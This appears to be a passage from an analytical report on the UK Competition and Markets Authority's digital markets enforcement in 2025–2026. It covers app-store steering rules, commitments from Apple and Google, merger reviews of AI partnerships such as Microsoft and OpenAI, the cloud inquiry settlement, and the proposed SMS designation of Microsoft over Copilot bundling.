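Google argues that assistants fall outside the search activity in which it has SMS, and that they could push rival search engines off the choice screen and send less traffic to publishers. The second objection overlaps with DuckDuckGo's, although the two firms want different outcomes. The first objection is awkward for the CMA, which left Gemini out of the designation partly because the evidence that people use it for search was mixed. Less than a year later, Cardell said people were increasingly using AI assistants as their search service. The CMA can answer that the rule governs how Google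 presents choices on Android and Chrome, not the assistants themselves. But if it accepts ChatGPT as a search service for the choice screen, it will find it harder to keep treating Gemini as something other than a search service.

The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA published the responses on 26 October. According to Wraight, it was still analysing them in early November. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

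### App payments and the iPhone's payment chip

On 30 June 2026 the CMA proposed rules on "steering" for both Apple and Google. Steering is when an app's developer tells customers about ways to pay outside the app store's own payment system. The draft rules would let developers do this and would keep the fees on such sales below the current commissions (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*).

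Apple called the proposal "highly intrusive" and a form of price regulation, according to iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026). A limit on fees is a kind of price regulation, but it is hard to see how the rule could work without one. If Apple could charge nearly the same commission on outside sales, developers would have little reason to send customers elsewhere. Deciding how to set the fee is more difficult. Hayter said the two platforms want it to reflect the value of what they provide. Many developers think value is a meaningless standard that the platforms would abuse, and say any fee should cover only costs.

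The CMA opened another consultation on 20 October about the iPhone's near-field communication (NFC) chip, which lets people pay by tapping their phone at a till. A conduct requirement could oblige Apple to give other companies access to the chip. British financial technology firms want access so that they can offer their own tap-to-pay services.

Neither the steering rules nor the NFC rule was final in mid-November. The CMA also planned to work in 2026 on browsers on Apple's devices and on how well other companies' connected devices work with Apple's.

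### The dispute over commitments

Byrne's charge that the mobile commitments are "legally meaningless" has some basis in law. *The UK digital markets regime in action*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that Apple and Google gave their commitments outside the DMCC Act's own mechanisms for commitments. Gurr defends the commitments by citing their speed and the threat of formal rules, and by arguing that people should judge commitments by their outcomes.

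The dates support Gurr on speed. The commitments took effect less than six months after the mobile designations. Google's first deadline under a binding search rule came 11 months after the search designation, and that rule mostly made an existing tool compulsory. The comparison slightly overstates the speed advantage of commitments, because the CMA used them for problems it already understood well. Nobody outside the CMA and the two firms can say much yet about outcomes.

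Gurr's point about escalation is weaker. The CMA published its draft publisher rule on 28 January 2026, imposed it on 3 June and gave Google until 3 December to comply with most of it. If Apple broke a commitment and the CMA took as long to replace it with a rule, Apple would have about ten months before it faced a binding duty. The CMA could perhaps move faster with a broken promise as evidence. Apple also has a reason to keep its word, since a formal rule might be stricter and would carry fines. The commitments therefore have some force because the CMA could replace them with rules, though it has not yet had to do so.

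Hayter makes a narrower case for commitments than Gurr does. He said they were the best route early in the regime, for relatively straightforward issues, but that people should not expect the CMA to prefer them in every case as the issues get trickier. The CMA has so far acted in line with this, consulting on conduct requirements for steering and the payment chip, where Apple has more money at stake. Hayter also said that commitments are "only as good as the monitoring and enforcement of them".

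Monitoring takes staff, and the Digital Markets Unit has far fewer than the 200 people once planned. It had 62 by early 2026, down 16%, which implies that it started with about 74 and that most of the shortfall comes from posts the CMA never filled. Since then, the CMA has imposed all three search rules, started monitoring the mobile commitments and opened an SMS investigation into Microsoft. It could still concentrate on a few cases and do those well. But Apple and Google can put far more lawyers and engineers on each rule, and a small unit will struggle to check their compliance reports while it writes new rules.

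## Did the CMA soften its scrutiny of AI companies and cloud providers?

The CMA reviewed several AI partnerships before Gurr arrived and stopped none of them, mostly because it decided that they fell outside merger law. The evidence of softening is stronger in cloud services. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended strategic market status (SMS) investigations into Amazon and Microsoft, but in March 2026 the board chose to negotiate with them instead. The board also decided to open an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, however, which could do more for rival AI companies than any of the partnership reviews did.

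### The CMA's concerns before Gurr

The CMA began studying foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, in May 2023. It published its first report that September, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The law firm Bird & Bird lists the seven principles the CMA proposed for the market: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Access, for example, means AI developers can get the inputs they need, such as computing power. The principles were not binding.

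By April 2024 the CMA's concerns were more specific. In the CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* it identified three main risks:

- Firms that control scarce inputs, such as computing power, could withhold them from competitors.
- Firms that already dominate a product, such as office software, could push its users towards their own AI.
- Partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers could add to the power those firms already have.

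The CMA has since examined partnerships under merger law, computing power through its cloud inquiry, and search and office software through its strategic market status (SMS) cases.

### The AI partnership reviews

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if one firm has gained enough control over another. The law recognises three levels of control. A firm has *material influence* if it can affect another company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has *de facto control* if it can decide that policy, even without a majority of the votes. The highest level is *legal control*, usually a majority shareholding. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

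The deal must also be large enough in the UK. Either the target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, or the two firms together must account for at least a quarter of the UK supply of a product or service. Once a deal is complete and public, the CMA has four months to send it to phase 2.

The CMA decided five AI cases between May 2024 and March 2025:

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | Legal ground |
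|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No power to review | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Cleared at phase 1 | It was a merger, but not one likely to reduce competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No power to review | Anthropic's UK turnover and the firms' combined share of supply were too small |
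| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No power to review | Alphabet had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No power to review | Microsoft had not moved up from material influence to de facto control |

The first four decisions came before the government appointed Gurr on 21 January 2025, so his appointment can't explain them. They also don't show the CMA looking for reasons not to intervene. It treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, even though Microsoft hired much of the staff and licensed the technology rather than buying the company.

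The Amazon case exposed a weakness in the law. The turnover test measures only sales, but an AI developer can attract billions of dollars in investment while selling very little in Britain.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. During the CMA's investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy for all of that time. This level of control could have brought the partnership within merger law, but the CMA had run out of time to act on it.

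The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains in a footnote why the CMA did not investigate the partnership sooner. Its merger staff thought the 2019 investment did not merit an investigation, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. They again decided not to investigate, because they thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreement had not changed that.

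The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. It started looking in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later with Microsoft's support. It considered three ways in which Microsoft might control the company:

- **Investment and governance:** Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and it got less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. It then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without its support. But most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".
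- **Computing power:** Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, which let it put significant pressure on the company. In January 2025 the two announced new terms. Microsoft would get the first chance to supply new capacity, and OpenAI could buy the rest elsewhere. Microsoft stayed the only supplier for the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.
- **Intellectual property:** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still use it too. In 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the project did not go ahead. It did reach a deal with Apple.

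The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. The CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, and it stressed that closing the case did not mean there were no concerns.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that Foxglove, a campaign group, said the decision showed the CMA had been "defanged", and pointed to the government's call for regulators to help growth. The timing makes this plausible, since the decision came six weeks after Gurr's appointment. But Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the decision, and the case had been running for more than a year. The CMA relied particularly on the new terms for computing power and cited both companies' replies from October 2024 for the details, so that change was apparently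 under way three months before Gurr arrived. The European Commission had also decided in 2024 that it could not review the partnership as a merger, though EU law requires a higher level of control than the UK's material influence test.

The legal conclusion is defensible but may have been close. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. In September 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders can't judge how strong the examples were.

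The delay probably helped Microsoft. If the CMA had decided in mid-2024, it would have had to assess a company that still depended on Microsoft for all its computing power. But Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* suggests the two firms may have loosened their ties partly because the CMA was investigating. Macfarlanes also suspects that the CMA was relieved to avoid a contentious review of a large American deal while the government was focused on growth. That may be true, but the CMA's decisions in 2019 and February 2023 not to investigate did more to limit its options.

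### The cloud inquiry and what followed

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, and AI developers are among their heaviest users. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of UK spending on cloud services. On 31 July 2025, the CMA concluded a market investigation that began in October 2023 and found that both companies have significant market power.

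The inquiry group, drawn from the CMA's independent panel, found three main problems. Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out, which discourages switching. Technical differences make it hard to run a system across two clouds. Microsoft also charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure, so a company that runs this software on Amazon's cloud tends to pay more. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023) records the group's recommendation that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations into AWS and Microsoft.

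The board took almost eight months to respond. On 25 March 2026 it decided not to open either cloud investigation for now, and it announced the alternative on 31 March in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). AWS and Microsoft had agreed to several changes for UK customers:

- Customers who switch provider can move their data out for free for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. This applies even if they move only one service.
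- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- The two firms will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Competitors can ask for technical information and features through a clear process.

Microsoft had already capped the cost of transfers between clouds in the UK and the EU in September 2025, in line with the EU's Data Act. The CMA's main gains were the longer switching period, the wider definition of switching, and the firms' agreement to write the terms on fees into UK contracts. Customers can enforce those contract terms, even though the CMA can't enforce the firms' voluntary promises. The CMA saw no material progress on software licensing.

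Gurr recused himself from the decision, and Justin Basini, the senior independent director, chaired the discussion. The board settled cloud and business software together, so Gurr took no part in deciding not to investigate Amazon, his former employer, or in deciding to investigate Microsoft.

Tommaso Valletti objected that a chair who steps aside from a case keeps their broader influence, and that objection still applies here. Gurr had chaired this board for over a year, and a month earlier he had defended voluntary changes before MPs, saying they were quicker than formal rules. The board's choice matches that preference, but other members may have shared it anyway, and there is no way to know what they would have done under a different chair.

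#### Reactions to the voluntary approach

IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* quotes Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a smaller British competitor, as saying that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS regime "will not provide real impact". The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group, asked the CMA to act quickly if Microsoft or Amazon fell short.

Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry group, was more positive. He had left the CMA early because of the "slow pace", according to a headline in The Stack, a technology news site. He told the site that the board's decision on cloud was "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach". He worried that a formal rule on how clouds must work together could hamper innovation. He was most concerned about Microsoft's licensing and strongly supported the new investigation. Meek's support is significant because he had criticised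 the CMA before and his own group had recommended a tougher course. However, he said he was taking the firms' cooperation with the CMA at face value.

Steptoe called the cloud settlement exceptional, even for a CMA that it described as moving from "ball-breaker to deal-maker". Apple and Google already had SMS when they gave their commitments on mobile platforms, so the CMA could go straight to drafting a rule. AWS does not have SMS, so if it broke its commitments, the CMA would need an SMS investigation of up to nine months as well as the ten or so months that a rule might take. AWS might therefore not face a binding duty for about 19 months, although the CMA could save time by drafting rules during the investigation.

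The board had promised to review progress after six months. On 16 October 2026 the CMA published an update on what the two firms had delivered and concluded that they could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two technical obstacles to using several clouds: the tools that control who can access which systems, and Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines. The CMA was still following up, but it was gathering evidence for further voluntary steps more than a year after its inquiry group had recommended formal investigations.

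### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

The CMA opened its SMS investigation into Microsoft on 14 May 2026. In June, Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour of designation. The Open Cloud Coalition put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million, though it represents cloud providers with an interest in the result.

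On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, which would become the third firm with SMS. The proposal covers five activities, as Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported:

1. personal computer operating systems, such as Windows
2. productivity software suites, which include Word and Excel
3. security software
4. server operating systems, which run the computers behind a company's network
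5. relational database management systems, which store and organise business records

The CMA found that Microsoft has a strong position in all five, largely because customers find it hard to switch. The CMA's concern about AI follows from that. Microsoft has built its AI assistant, Copilot, into software that most British offices already use. If an office would rather use Anthropic's Claude to summarise its documents and draft its emails, Claude needs access to files held in Microsoft's software. If Microsoft gives Copilot better access, or includes it in a package the office already pays for, Anthropic could lose the customer even if Claude does the job better.

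The CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose their AI tools, whether Copilot's competitors can compete on equal terms, and whether bundling discourages customers from using alternatives. It has not found that Microsoft is restricting competition in these ways. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, quotes Microsoft's reply that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them alongside competing services. This answers only part of the CMA's concern, because a product can work with its competitors' tools and still have an advantage from bundling or from better access than those tools get.

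In the OpenAI case, the CMA worried that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from companies that compete with its office software, but it now worries that Microsoft could keep competing AI models out of that software. The SMS regime suits this concern better than merger law, because under it the CMA doesn't need to show that Microsoft controls another company. In its article on the OpenAI decision, Macfarlanes predicted that the CMA would deal with AI through SMS cases on other products instead of investigating foundation models directly, though it expected one of those cases to be about cloud.

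The CMA also declined to wait for regulators abroad, although Cardell wants to leave more global mergers to them. In 2025 the European Commission accepted promises from Microsoft about Teams, its workplace messaging and video software, and Microsoft voluntarily extended them to Britain. The CMA noted that it could not enforce these promises, and it was not sure that action elsewhere would solve any problems it found.

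The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. It must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### Why did the CMA hold back?

Merger law explains most of the partnership decisions. Three of the four cases that the CMA said it could not review depended on how much control the larger firm had, and the fourth depended on size. Merger law doesn't explain the cloud decision, because the CMA had the power to open SMS investigations and had received a recommendation to do so.

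For cloud, the government's growth agenda is a better explanation. The board's decision gives some support for this, since it listed the strategic steer among its factors. Under the steer, the CMA should use its digital powers "independently, flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively" to create opportunities for growth. "Collaboratively" describes the approach to AWS and Microsoft well. But the board cited the same steer when it decided to investigate Microsoft's software, and argued that more choice of AI tools would raise productivity. The steer seems to have encouraged the CMA to negotiate first, without stopping it from using formal powers where negotiation had failed, as it had on licensing.

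Staffing probably mattered too. The board weighed whether it had enough capacity, and its digital markets staff were already stretched. A small unit might choose to open one new SMS investigation rather than two or three even without political pressure. If staffing was a factor, whoever decided how many people to hire is partly responsible.

The effect of American trade pressure is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The CMA designated Google and Apple less than two months later and has since proposed to designate Microsoft, so the threat did not stop it from acting against American firms. The threat could still have made voluntary changes more attractive to the CMA than binding rules. The board did not include trade in its published reasons for the cloud decision,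 but a regulator would be unlikely to disclose such a reason.

The cloud decision is consistent with Gurr's view that a regulator should be quick, predictable and easy for investors to work with. But he had at most an indirect influence on it, and he arrived too late for most of the partnership reviews. His argument for growth is about business investment in general. Neither that argument nor his time as chair of the Alan Turing Institute shows how serious he thinks the risks of AI are, or whether he thinks AI companies need closer scrutiny than other firms.
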